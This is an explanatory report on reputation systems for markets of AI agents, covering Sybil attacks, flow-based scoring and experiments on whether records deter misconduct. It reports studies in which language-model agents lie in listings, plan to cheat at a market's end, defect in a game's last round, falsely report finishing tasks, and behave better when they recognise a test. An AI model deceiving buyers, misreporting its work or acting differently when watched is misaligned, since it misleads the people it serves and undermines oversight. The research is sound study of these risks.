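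This reply answers part of the criticism. A forger can move an unfiltered average for a third of a cent, but that won't fool a furniture maker that counts only four reviewers it trusts. The forger would have to corrupt one of those reviewers or get onto the furniture maker's list, and the study doesn't estimate what either would cost.

Those reviewers are hard to find. Excluding the flagged ones, BNB Smart Chain had 31 reviewers in May, Base about 290 and Ethereum about 160. Some of these may be unreliable, and few are likely to read Polish. Xiong and colleagues say that the services meant to judge reviewers don't yet exist, although companies such as Quicknode, Helixa and TrustAgent have made a start by filtering ratings. For most purchases, the buyer's main problem may be that nobody it trusts has rated the seller.

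### Has anyone lost money?

Nobody has shown that a forged rating in these registries caused a buyer to lose money. Xiong and colleagues didn't study losses, and none of the other counts links a false score to a bad purchase. To establish that link, a researcher would need to know which scores a buyer saw, which seller it would otherwise have chosen and whether the work was bad.

Individual losses are probably small so far. Jin and colleagues found 11.6 million x402 payments on Base over 30 days, averaging 5.5 cents each. It is also unclear how many buyers look at the ratings before they pay.

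The forgers' motives are also uncertain. Some may be building reputations for when agents handle larger sums, while others may want rewards for activity. Among the web services on BNB Smart Chain for which Xiong and colleagues found descriptions, 83 per cent offered rewards or "task farming", in which people complete set activities to earn tokens. If ratings count as activity, people could be posting them without caring whether any buyer reads them.

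## How forged endorsements can be made expensive

A forged rating on Base costs about a quarter of a cent, partly because the registry treats a new wallet like any other. Legal identities and personhood credentials could stop one person from posing as many, but they need an issuer that the whole market accepts. Without such an issuer, designers need a score that extra identities can't raise unless their owner also spends real money.

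### Why strangers can't prove that they are separate

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur studied networks in which strangers' computers store one another's files. Keeping copies of a file on three computers protects it only if a different person controls each one. Douceur found that it was practically impossible for a user in a large network to confirm this without a trusted authority.

The user could send each computer a puzzle that takes an ordinary machine a minute to solve. An attacker with ten times the computing power can solve ten puzzles in that minute and pass as ten people. If the user sends the puzzles at different times, even an ordinary machine can solve them one after another and pass as any number of people.

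Asking accepted members to vouch for newcomers doesn't stop one attacker from gaining many identities. If three endorsements are enough, an attacker with three accepted identities can admit as many more as it likes. Even an attacker with one ordinary machine can exploit members who test newcomers at different times. In a network of 300 honest members, it could present a different identity to each group of three and get 100 identities admitted.

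These tests work only if everyone has nearly equal resources, all members test all newcomers at the same moment, and each newcomer needs more vouchers than there are dishonest members. An agent market can't meet these conditions, since some operators own data centres and others use laptops. But Douceur's proof is about telling identities apart, and a scoring rule doesn't have to do that if extra identities bring no advantage.

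### Why a score needs a starting point

In 2005 Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that a large class of scoring rules can't achieve this. As Traupman summarises the result, a reputation system is vulnerable to Sybil attacks if its scores would stay the same when participants swapped names. Such a system scores everyone by the pattern of ratings alone.

The rule fails because a bad translation seller can copy the whole market. The seller creates one fake participant for each real one and has the fakes rate each other exactly as the real participants do. The fake copy of the best translator then has the same pattern of ratings around it as the real one, so the rule must give both the same score, and the bad seller ties for first place. At the median price of a rating, copying all 122,798 ratings on Base in May would have cost about $330, plus the fees for registering the fake agents. Loiseau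 (2016) adds in the lecture slides *Network Economics* that no such rule can protect its rankings even if an attacker can create only one extra identity.

The copied market's weakness is that nobody real has any connection to it. A rule that starts from the furniture maker and follows only the trust that it and its contacts have given would never reach the copy. A score computed this way also suits buyers who want different things. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a protocol whose guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if the groups have incompatible tastes.

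The starting point can also be a few participants that everyone agrees to trust. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) takes this approach for file-sharing networks. Each computer divides its trust among the computers that have sent it good files. A computer's score is the share of time a random walker would spend there if it moved from computer to computer, choosing each step in proportion to that trust.

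Fake computers that trust only each other would trap the walker. To prevent this, the walker has a fixed chance (say 10 per cent) at every step of jumping to one of a few pre-trusted computers. Suppose 900 of 1,000 computers are fakes that no honest computer trusts. The fakes would end up with 90 per cent of the trust if the walker jumped to any computer at random, but with none if it jumped only to pre-trusted ones.

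The fakes can still gain trust from honest users' mistakes. If honest computers give the fakes 1 per cent of their trust and the fakes pass none back, the fakes end up with about 8 per cent of all trust, because the walker stays among them for ten steps on average each time it reaches them. Creating more fakes doesn't increase that share.

Kamvar and colleagues call the pre-trusted computers essential and warn against including any that belong to a malicious group. They suggest choosing very few, such as those of the network's designers, and leave better selection methods to later research. Competing companies in an open market could find it difficult to agree on whom to trust.

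### Using the buyer's own payments

Ramji and colleagues at Circle, the company behind the stablecoin USDC, avoid that choice by starting from the providers a buyer has already paid. Their system, Anduin, needs only the payments already on public blockchains, not reviews or deposits.

1. Draw a link from every buyer to every provider it has paid in the past 90 days, and label the link with the amount.
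2. List the providers that the furniture maker's agent has paid.
3. Find the other customers of those providers, whom the researchers call co-users.
4. List the providers that these co-users have paid and the furniture maker hasn't. These are the candidates.
5. Score each candidate by its maximum flow. If every link were a pipe as wide as the payment it stands for, this would be the most water that could run from the furniture maker to the candidate.

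Ramji and colleagues compare three scoring rules in an example where the furniture maker has paid a dictionary service $4. Customer A has paid the dictionary service $8 and a translation seller $8, and customer B has paid each of them $1.

| Rule | What happens to the furniture maker's $4 pipe | Seller's score |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum flow | A and B share it | 4 |
| Summed flow | A and B each get a separate $4 pipe, of which A can use $4 and B $1 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
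| Amplified flow | It becomes twice as wide because two co-users connect it to the seller, and they can share the $8 in any way | 8 |

Plain maximum flow often gives good candidates the same score. Once a candidate's score reaches the total the buyer has spent, further support from other customers can't raise it. In the researchers' data, this rule produced ties for 78 per cent of buyers. The other two rules give more credit when several customers have chosen the same seller.

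### Why extra wallets don't raise the score

Suppose an attacker sets up a fake translation seller that only the attacker's own wallets have paid. Every route from the furniture maker to the fake seller must then pass through one of those wallets. To be on a route, a wallet must also have paid a provider that the furniture maker uses, such as the dictionary.

If the attacker's wallets have paid those providers $50 in total, no more than $50 of flow can reach the fake seller, so its score can't exceed 50 under any of the three rules. Splitting the $50 among 10,000 wallets doesn't raise this limit. Having the wallets pay the fake seller $1 million doesn't raise it either, because that money only moves between the attacker's own accounts.

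The proof uses a standard theorem that the flow through a network can't exceed the total width of a cut, which is a set of pipes that every route must cross. Here the cut consists of the attacker's payments to honest providers. The summed and amplified rules widen only the furniture maker's pipes, so the cut's total width stays the same.

Payments on a blockchain have another advantage over ratings, because an attacker can't take them back to lower a rival's score. Suppose a buyer trusts seller A for 5 points and a rival for 1, and A trusts the rival for 5. Under maximum flow, the rival scores 6 and A scores 5. If A withdraws its rating of the rival, the rival falls to 1 and A moves ahead. For this reason, Loiseau says maximum flow protects a participant's score but not the ranking. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, consider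 the ranking safe too, but they define an attack as adding identities and links, not withdrawing them.

### How well Anduin worked on real payments

Ramji and colleagues tested the rules on the 66 million payments they had collected. They calculated scores from the 90 days before 21 June 2026, then checked which new provider each buyer paid first over the next 30 days. Of 136,646 buyers, only 3,656 bought anything in those 30 days. The test covers the 813 of them whose first new provider was one that at least two buyers had already paid.

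Each buyer had 381 candidates on average, so a random guess would have put the right one first about 0.3 per cent of the time. The researchers also calculated the lowest cost of raising a fake seller in all 813 buyers' lists, assuming a fee of 1.7 cents per payment. The first three rules in the table are simpler methods used for comparison.

| Rule | Put the next provider first | Cost of first place | Cost of the top 5 | Cost of the top 25 |
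|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $7,350 | $310 |
| Total spending by co-users | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of co-users (collaborative filtering) | 23.2% | $358 | $138 | $50 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $2,420 | $898 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $1,420 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,661 | $554 |

Amplified flow is about as accurate as collaborative filtering, the method behind "customers who bought this also bought" lists, but it costs 23 times as much to manipulate. The $8,259 cost of reaching first place is 20 per cent of what the 813 buyers had spent. A version that gives less weight to large payments was slightly more accurate, at 23.6 per cent, but the researchers didn't calculate its attack costs.

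The protection is much weaker below first place. Getting into the top 25 for all 813 buyers costs $554, or 68 cents per buyer. This would matter mainly to purchasing agents that compare prices among the first 25 candidates instead of always hiring the top one.

Large buyers are also cheap to target, because an attacker only has to beat the best honest candidate's score, which can be small compared with what a large buyer spends. The biggest buyer had spent $12,612 in 90 days, and an attacker could take first place on its list for $291, about two days of its spending. If agent markets grow, honest scores should rise and make forgery more expensive.

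Time may also be a useful defence. The most accurate version, which counted the days on which a buyer had paid a provider, put the right provider first for 25.5 per cent of buyers. A forger would need thirty days to fake thirty days of payments. Ramji and colleagues left this version out of their main cost comparison because they could not put a price on waiting.

### Ways around the spending limit

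The limit applies to each fake seller separately. After paying $8,259 to honest providers, an attacker could use the same wallets to support 25 fake sellers and fill the whole first page of results. The additional payments would move between the attacker's own accounts and cost only fees. Stannat and colleagues note that maximum flow has this weakness in general, since it caps the score of one fake identity but not the combined score of all of them.

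An attacker that pays $50 to a dictionary service also receives $50 worth of lookups, which it may need or be able to resell. The attack could therefore cost much less than the amount spent, and close to nothing for an established company that already buys from the same providers as its victims.

A more serious problem arises if an attacker secretly owns a provider that the buyer already uses. Ramji and colleagues assume this never happens. Suppose the furniture maker has spent $100 with such a provider. The attacker can then create a wallet that pays both this provider and a fake translation seller, and both payments stay in the attacker's accounts. Under summed or amplified flow, each wallet can add up to $100 to the fake seller's score for two fees totalling 3.4 cents, so ten wallets would add $1,000 for 34 cents.

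Plain maximum flow would hold up better, because the $100 pipe would keep the same capacity however many wallets the attacker created. The most accurate rule is therefore more dangerous than plain maximum flow when its main assumption fails. Purchasing agents that try many cheap services will sometimes buy from a dishonest one, so a cautious version of Anduin might follow only payments to providers that the buyer has checked.

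### Limiting the money at risk

*AgentValve*, an October 2026 proposal, addresses the reuse problem by having each payment use up trust. One agent's trust in another is measured in dollars and rises when the first pays the second and reports being satisfied. A few agents chosen in advance supply the initial trust. A buyer can pay a seller only if a chain of trust connects them and every link has enough trust left to cover the payment.

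For example, satisfactory purchases might have given the furniture maker $300 of trust in a timber supplier's agent, and that agent $250 of trust in translation agent 731. When the furniture maker pays $200 for a manual, a smart contract transfers the money and reserves $200 of trust on each of the two links. Until the furniture maker gives feedback, only $100 on the first link and $50 on the second are available for other payments.

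| Buyer's feedback | What happens to the reserved $200 | Direct trust in agent 731 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Both links get it back | Rises by $200 |
| Neutral, or none before the deadline | Both links get it back | No change |
| Negative | Both links lose it for good | No change |

The guarantee comes from another cut. If two honest agents each trust an attacker's agents for $10, every payment from an honest buyer to the attacker must use part of that $20, so honest buyers can have at most $20 at risk with the attacker's sellers at any one time, however many sellers there are. In simulations, the amount at risk stayed the same as the number of fake identities rose to 10,000. Two rules that added up feedback from the whole market allowed 10,000 times as much to be at risk with 10,000 fakes as with one.

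| | Anduin | AgentValve |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | Ranks sellers | Allows or blocks payments |
| What it limits | The score of each fake seller | The money that honest buyers have at risk with all fake sellers together |
| What sets the limit | The attacker's payments to honest providers that the buyer uses | The trust that honest agents extend to the attacker |
| Starting point | The buyer's past payments | Agents chosen in advance, called TrustRoots |

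AgentValve's limit is more useful to a buyer worried about losing money, but it applies only at any one time. If nobody reports a fraud before the deadline, the trust becomes available again and the seller can repeat the fraud. This is a danger for the furniture maker, which may not learn about bad Polish for ten months. With a one-month deadline, a seller trusted for $200 could sell ten worthless manuals in that time and collect $2,000. A longer deadline would reduce this risk but tie up trust in honest sellers for longer.

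Dishonest buyers can also destroy trust between honest agents by giving good sellers negative feedback. An attacker first has to buy from honest sellers, and the damage can't exceed what it pays them multiplied by one less than the maximum number of links in a chain. With chains of up to six links, paying honest sellers $100 could destroy at most $500 of trust. But an attacker that gets a refund can still do the damage. It could also block a route without destroying any trust by repeatedly reserving it and letting the deadline pass.

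### A market too thin for chains of trust

AgentValve needs many trust links to work well, and today's agent market has few. The researchers built a network from payments between owners of registered agents on Ethereum. It had 1,055 owners and 1,628 links, and only 1.8 per cent of possible buyer–seller pairs had any chain of trust between them. They then tried 100 payments of about $12 or less between connected pairs. Even with up to eight chains of ten links each, only half went through. Most of the others failed because the links couldn't carry enough trust by any route.

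The real figure would probably be lower, because the researchers counted every past transfer as a satisfied purchase. Much of the network also depended on a few links, and removing the most important one disconnected 12 per cent of the pairs. In an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six links from each, all 100 test payments went through, so AgentValve might work in a larger market.

Running the checks on Ethereum costs between 4 and 21 cents for a payment over a single link. That is affordable when buying a $200 manual but too much for most agent payments, which average nine cents.

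### Who gets left out

Anduin can't recommend providers to a buyer that hasn't bought anything. Ramji and colleagues suggest starting such buyers with a list of approved providers, which brings back the central gatekeeper that open markets were meant to avoid. A new seller has no score until it wins a customer that shares a provider with the buyer. Even among the 813 established buyers in the test, 9 per cent chose a provider that wasn't on their list of candidates.

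Under AgentValve, a new seller can pay a fee to receive an equal amount of trust from a TrustRoot. To take a $200 order, it must pay $200, which is its profit on two and a half manuals. The seller never gets the fee back, so it would gain nothing from a single $200 fraud. But like any entry fee, it also burdens honest newcomers.

### Customers who paid and regretted it

A payment shows that somebody bought a service, but not whether they were satisfied with it. In Ramji and colleagues' data, 51 per cent of buyer–provider pairs had only one payment. Some of these customers may have needed nothing more, while others may have been cheated and never returned. Anduin counts both as support, so a $500 payment lost to fraud supports the seller's score more than a satisfied customer's $5 purchase.

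The test doesn't measure quality either. It checks whether a rule can predict a buyer's next purchase, and a buyer can easily choose a bad seller. Repeat purchases are better evidence, at least for services whose faults customers notice. But a company that can't read Polish might return to a bad Polish translator several times.

A good seller that turns bad is even harder to catch. *SybilGuard* (Yu, 2008) describes this weakness in reputation systems based on past behaviour. Anduin has no negative ratings, so a seller that starts cheating keeps its score until its old payments fall outside the 90-day window, and payments from new victims raise it further.

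AgentValve counts negative feedback, but a patient seller can still build up trust and then exploit it. If agent 731 translates a $200 manual well for each of twenty customers, their positive feedback adds $4,000 of direct trust. The agent can then accept prepaid orders from all twenty at once and deliver nothing. Because the identities and endorsements are all genuine, only a deposit or the prospect of future business could deter the agent.

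## Does keeping a record predict or improve an agent's behaviour?

Even if every identity and endorsement behind an agent's record is genuine, the record may not deter misconduct or predict how well the agent will do its next job. An agent that ignores its ratings may still do reliably good work, so its record predicts its behaviour well without improving it. Another agent may work carefully only while its rating affects its sales, so its record is a poor guide to how it will act when the rating no longer does.

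Deterrence mainly targets the operator, who collects the money. But operators leave many decisions to the model, so researchers have tested whether models themselves behave better when they have a reputation.

### An early success among simulated agents

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested 20 agents running GPT-4o mini in three situations. The first was the prisoner's dilemma. As in Friedman and Resnick's game, cheating always earns more in a single round, but two cooperators do better than two cheats. The instructions for this game described half the agents as self-interested and half as altruistic. In the second situation, agents could join an energy-saving scheme that helped everyone but inconvenienced those who joined. In the third, one agent invested money with another, which could keep or break its promise to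 share the proceeds.

With the reputation system, RepuNet, each agent wrote an assessment of its partner and its own standing after every meeting. Agents could also pass on gossip and stop dealing with a partner. The table shows how often agents cooperated in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
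| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The effect is very large, and it held in the prisoner's dilemma when Ren and colleagues switched to two other models. Gossip added little, perhaps because the agents were too polite to criticise each other often. About 90 per cent of the gossip in the energy-saving test was positive, so agents passed on few warnings.

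However, RepuNet both let agents use reputations to avoid cheats and prompted them to reflect on how others saw them. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the prospect of losing partners and how much from the prompts. The agents also couldn't change their names or pay for praise.

### Weaker results with random partners and careless buyers

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) was a harder test of reputation. It used five models, one of them in two modes, and instructed every agent to maximise its own points. In each round, agents met a random partner and saw what that partner had done in the previous three rounds. After each round, there was an 80 per cent chance of another. The study proved that cooperation could be a rational strategy under these conditions, and collected more than 50,000 decisions across four games and several arrangements.

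| Arrangement | Gain achieved, as a share of the gain from full cooperation |
|---|---|
| Single game, no help | 7% |
| Reputation, showing the partner's recent actions | 32% |
| Reputation, also showing how the partner's earlier partners had behaved | 23% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that can act for the players | 70% |
| Contracts that move points between players | 80% |

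Both kinds of reputation did much worse than contracts, and the gap between them is smaller than the uncertainty in the figures. Models also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. In further prisoner's dilemma tests, reputation worked better when another round was less likely, which is the opposite of what should happen if agents care about their future dealings.

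RepuNet's agents could choose their partners, and half of the agents in its prisoner's dilemma had altruistic instructions. Tewolde and colleagues tested agents without either advantage. A market for translations is between the two experiments, because buyers can choose sellers but can't count on altruism.

Reputation also fails if buyers don't act on it. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) used GPT-5.1 to simulate markets in which four experts sold repairs to four customers over 16 rounds. Only the experts could see whether a problem was large or small, so they could sell a cheap repair that wouldn't fix a large problem, or charge the high price for cheap work. In some markets customers could recognise experts they had used before, and in others the experts' labels changed every round. Erlei and Meub ran 15 markets for each version.

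Almost all experts instructed to care only about their own income planned to cheat, whether or not customers could recognise them. Letting customers recognise them cut the market's total income from about $244 to $155. When experts had no instructed goal, recognition raised total income from $234 to $322, and experts planned to sell inadequate repairs about six percentage points less often. Customers mostly looked for low prices and kept returning to experts who had cost them money. Each customer knew only its own history, so the experiment doesn't test a shared record. A shared record would have the same weakness, though, if purchasing agents sorted sellers by price.

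### Do agents respond to incentives or to wording?

A marketplace often can't check a seller's claims and has to rely on complaints. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated this problem with product data from 3,350 real brands. Thirty merchants, each run by a language model, wrote listings over six rounds. Even when the merchants were told to be honest, 63 to 80 per cent of the claims they added under competitive pressure were false.

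The marketplace in the simulation sees only a complaint rate, D, which includes mistaken complaints from satisfied buyers. It lowers a seller's rating, r, which runs from 0 to 1, by

penalty = c × (1 + 3.6r) × max(0, D − 0.075)

Here c sets the overall severity of the penalty. Complaint rates up to 7.5 per cent carry no penalty, which protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. Above that level, the penalty is 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect rating as for one with a rating of zero, because buyers check trusted sellers less carefully and so report fewer of their lies. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91 per cent under a simple penalty on every complaint.

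Yang and colleagues then tested whether the penalty made merchants more honest, using four versions of the market and four models.

| Version | Penalty for complaints | Extra message to the merchant |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | None |
| B | No | A general suggestion to review its work |
| C | Yes | The same general suggestion |
| D | Yes | A note, sent after its rating fell, telling it to undo its last change |

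Merchants lied about as often in version C as in version B, so the penalty alone had little effect. Version D, which kept a note in the merchant's memory, cut the share of false claims by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two.

The researchers interpret this as self-interested honesty, since merchants stopped lying when it reduced their sales. But the note contained the words "whatever you CHANGED in your last listing is hurting you" and an instruction to reverse the change, which a merchant could follow without caring about sales. When the researchers tried a version of the note that appeared in every round, merchants became honest even in a market where lying didn't lower their ratings, which suggests that wording alone can produce much of the effect. The note could also make listings less honest. If a competitor organised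 false complaints after a merchant added a true claim, following the note would mean removing that claim.

Another wording change in the study, an added warning about damage to the merchant's reputation, lowered the false share to 48 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini and 43 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the share stayed above 70 per cent for the other two models.

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave ten GPT-4o sellers a clear reason to cheat. A good product cost $4 to make and sold for $8, while a bad one cost $2 and also sold for $8 if the seller lied about it. Ten buyers rated their purchases over ten rounds. When questioned before acting, every seller planned to exploit the end of the market, 63 per cent planned to return under a new name, and 23 per cent planned to build trust on small sales before cheating on large ones.

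Yet only about 13 per cent of sales were bad products sold as good ones. This is weak evidence that reputation worked, because buyers had so much money that they bought every item on offer. A bad rating therefore lost a seller no sales, and a seller interested only in profit would have lied every time. The instructions had warned sellers that some goods might not sell, and that warning may have restrained them more than the actual market did.

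In a second version, sellers could attach an $8 deposit to a product, which they lost if a buyer proved they had lied. The share of dishonest sales fell to 3 per cent. A shrewd seller could still have lied without posting a deposit, because buyers would have bought the product anyway. The researchers also let sellers exchange messages and added news of rising fees, a price war or debts, which they expected to encourage cheating. Without deposits, dishonest sales instead fell from about 46 per run to fewer than 10, although the profit from lying hadn't changed.

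These results suggest that models respond to what their instructions and messages emphasise, and only loosely to the money at stake. Ratings can still be useful, because an operator who sees sales fall can rewrite the agent's instructions, much as the note did in version D. None of these experiments included an operator who could do this, or who could tell the agent to cheat more cleverly. Most of them also used models well behind the best ones now available. When Yang and colleagues told merchants to lie just enough to stay within the 7.5 per cent allowance, the merchants lied far too much and lost their ratings, but a stronger model might get the amount right.

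### What 300 clean jobs show

Even if ratings don't change an agent's behaviour, they may help buyers predict it. Suppose an agent has completed 300 jobs without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1 per cent and each job were independent, the chance of such a record would be 0.99^300, or 4.9 per cent. An agent with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to have a clean record, so the buyer can be about 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than 1 per cent.

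Dividing 3 by the number of clean jobs gives roughly the upper confidence limit on the failure rate. After 3,000 clean jobs, the limit is about 0.1 per cent. Showing that failures happen less than once in a million jobs takes about three million clean jobs. A single failure in 300 jobs raises the limit from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

A buyer who searches a large market has to be more careful about trusting a clean record. If 1,000 sellers each fail on 1 per cent of jobs, about 49 of them will, by luck, complete 300 jobs without a failure. Their clean records will put them at the top of the list, though they are no better than the rest.

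The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure. If buyers notice only half of all bad translations, 300 apparently clean jobs rule out only failure rates above 2 per cent. Agents' own reports can't make up for the failures that buyers miss. In the two-week test of agents with email and file access, Shapira and colleagues found that several agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed that they hadn't. One kind of false report was an agent saying it had deleted confidential information that was still accessible.

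Finally, a record is a good predictor only if the agent's past jobs resemble the next one. A record of work on furniture manuals is weak evidence of how an agent will handle medical leaflets. A change of model can weaken that evidence further, so *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* proposes discarding evidence from before the change.

### Agents that share a model can fail together

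Suppose ten translation agents run the same model and each has completed 300 jobs without a failure. If mistakes affect each job independently, it may be reasonable to infer from the combined 3,000 jobs that the failure rate is at most 0.1 per cent. But a faulty update from the developer, or an attacker's message that misleads the model, could make all ten agents start failing on the same day. If they did all 3,000 jobs in one month, buyers have only one month of evidence about how often such days occur.

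Even a weak connection between jobs matters. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of any two jobs, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. For estimating an average failure rate, n jobs are worth about

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.01, 3,000 jobs are worth about 97. The limit on the failure rate is then roughly 3 per cent instead of 0.1.

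Shared models also weaken second opinions. If the furniture maker hires another agent to check the Polish, and it runs on the same model as the translator, both may treat the same wrong word as correct. Two clean records would then give the furniture maker little more protection than one.

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this concern with a system that combines several agents' answers to the same question. The system limits the total influence of agents that run the same model. It also gives less weight to an agent whose current answer looks suspicious, however good its record. On a set of mathematics problems where an attacker controlled some of the agents, the system answered 62.0 per cent correctly, compared with 54.4 per cent for the best rival method. The comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how often agents on one model make the same mistake.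 The system also has to know which model each agent runs, and sellers may misreport that.

### Honest until the large job

A longer record makes it easier to rule out random failures but not deliberate betrayal, because the seller chooses when to betray a buyer. A careful seller and a patient cheat both do good work on $200 manuals, so another good manual doesn't help a buyer tell them apart.

In a hypothetical group of 100 sellers, 78 always do good work, 20 are careless and ruin three jobs in ten, and two are cheats that do every small job well but deliver nothing when a buyer prepays $20,000. The furniture maker considers only sellers with a record of ten small jobs done well.

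| | All sellers | Sellers with ten clean small jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Good sellers | 78 | 78 |
| Careless sellers | 20 | 0.6 on average |
| Patient cheats | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that a $200 manual goes wrong | 6% | 0.2% |
| Chance that a $20,000 catalogue goes wrong | 8% | 2.7% |

Requiring ten clean jobs removes nearly all the careless sellers but neither of the two cheats, so the cheats' share of sellers rises from 2 to 2.5 per cent. Requiring 300 or 3,000 would leave that share almost unchanged. In practice, the share might grow, because operators who know that buyers trust long records have more reason to build one and then cheat.

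An agent that didn't plan a betrayal from the start may still steal once a job is large enough to be worth it, the kind of temptation that Gatta and colleagues model. It may also change its behaviour because it knows that no more business will follow. De Melo, Feng and colleagues tested this in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), using a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against programmed partners. They ran 180 games with each of three recent models. In half of the games, the partner was generous, rewarding cooperation and often forgiving cheating.

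The three models cooperated with generous partners in 91 per cent of rounds on average. In the last round, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always cheated. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the researchers had described its partner as cooperative, but not always if they had described it as competitive. Anyone predicting GPT-5.2's last move from its first 19 rounds would have expected cooperation and been wrong every time. The older models in the study did not switch like this in the last round.

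Which model was playing predicted behaviour in the last round better than its earlier behaviour in that game did, which strengthens the case for keeping separate records on models. The experiment is a limited guide to markets because the models knew which round was the last, whereas an agent selling translations seldom knows that a customer won't return. But the agent's operator knows when it plans to close the business, and can change the agent's instructions just before then.

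### Agents that behave better when watched

Developers and outside testers have found that some recent models can recognise when they are being tested and behave better during the test. In *SODE* (2026), a set of experiments on social behaviour in language models, some models also acted differently when told that others could observe them.

A translation model may recognise a standard test passage and take more care with it than with a customer's manual, which is a serious problem for watchtowers that rate agents on test jobs. Testers can reduce the risk by buying ordinary translations through ordinary accounts, as mystery shoppers do in stores. They also need to vary the size of the jobs, since an agent could learn that tests are always small and cheap.

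Records of real jobs are less vulnerable, because an agent that behaves well when its work is recorded will also behave well for the next buyer who keeps a record. The danger is misconduct that the record can't capture. A seller might translate every manual carefully because customers will rate the translations, but copy the confidential product designs that came with the manuals. Its 300 good reviews would be accurate but wouldn't reveal the copying.

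### Why an imperfect record can still help

Defenders of reputation can reply that a record only has to be better than no information. In the example of 100 sellers, checking for ten clean jobs cuts the risk on a $200 manual from 6 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Even for the $20,000 catalogue, where the record can't expose the cheats, the risk falls by two-thirds because the check screens out the careless sellers. Employers still ask job applicants for references, which have the same weakness.

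Buyers can also match the size of a job to the evidence. Suppose the furniture maker accepts an expected loss of at most $20 per order and assumes the highest failure rate that is plausible given a clean record.

| Clean jobs | Highest plausible failure rate | Largest order |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | $200 |
| 300 | About 1% | $2,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | $20,000 |

These limits protect against honest mistakes. To protect against patient cheats as well, they should depend on the value of past work and rise slowly. If a seller starts with a $200 order and can double the size each time, its eighth order can be $25,600, which is more than the $25,400 it received for the first seven combined.

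A stricter rule could cap a seller's unfinished orders at a tenth of the value of its completed work. The seller would then have to complete $200,000 of work before taking a $20,000 order. At a profit of $80 on every $200, it would have earned $80,000 honestly by then, and skipping the work on the large order would earn it $12,000 more than doing it. Most operators would lose more than that by giving up the business, but one that was about to close anyway might still cheat.

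### What data would settle it

To test whether records deter bad behaviour, researchers need to vary the penalty and the wording separately. Some sellers would lose business after complaints and others wouldn't, and half of each group would receive the same note about their ratings. Buyers would need limited budgets, so that a bad rating reduced sales. Operators should be free to rewrite their agents' instructions between rounds, since they are the people the market is trying to deter. A real marketplace could go further by hiding ratings for a random selection of sellers and having experts judge the work without knowing which group it came from.

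Testing whether records predict behaviour requires less intervention than testing whether they improve it. A marketplace could freeze its records on a set date, have experts check a random sample of later jobs, and see whether the records predicted failures better than the seller's price or model name did. It should report small and large jobs separately and count how often agents on the same model failed on the same day.

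Rare fraud will be the hardest to measure. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one large job in 10,000 ends in fraud, a market would need about 30,000 large jobs without any. Most payments between agents are still worth only a few cents, so collecting that evidence will take a long time.

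## Does a record mean anything at another organisation?

Suppose agent 731 earned its 300 reviews translating furniture manuals on one marketplace and now applies for work with a hospital that buys through another. The hospital's software has to read the reviews and check who wrote them and whether anyone has altered them. Even then, the reviews help only if success at translating furniture manuals helps predict success at translating patient leaflets.

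Standards mostly help organisations read and check an agent's record. ERC-8004 gives every rating the same fields, and a verifiable credential carries a signature that any buyer can check, but neither shows a buyer such as a hospital whether the agent's old jobs resemble the work it needs done. The survey *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2025) found that reputation systems are hard to move from one field to another because designers build each one around a particular use.

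*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) distinguishes reputation, an agent's public history, from trust, a private threshold that each buyer sets for each situation. The history can move between organisations, but each buyer still has to set its own threshold.

### The same agents on different blockchains

The ERC-8004 registries allow a rough test of whether scores carry over. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong and colleagues found 629 agents whose files listed registrations on at least two main networks. For each pair of chains, they ranked the agents rated on both by their average rating on each chain, then measured the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings agreed perfectly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

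| Pair of chains | Agents rated on both | Correlation | Probability of one this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNB Smart Chain and Base | 159 | 0.05 | 56% |
| Ethereum and Base | 28 | 0.14 | 48% |

They left out the third pair, Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain, because it had only two such agents. The sample of 159 is large enough to make a true correlation much above 0.2 unlikely. The sample of 28 is compatible with a true correlation as high as about 0.5.

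These results don't show that an agent works well on one chain and badly on another. Nearly all the BNB Smart Chain averages fell between 90 and 100, so they barely distinguish one agent from another. Reviewers there often rated "personality", while those on Base often rated "contractrisk". Many of the ratings came from wallets with a shared funder, and nobody verifies an owner's statement that two listings are the same agent. Honest ratings of the same attribute might carry over between chains, even though the scores in these registries don't. Xiong and colleagues advise repairing each chain's ratings before sharing them, because otherwise manipulation would spread from the weakest chain to the rest.

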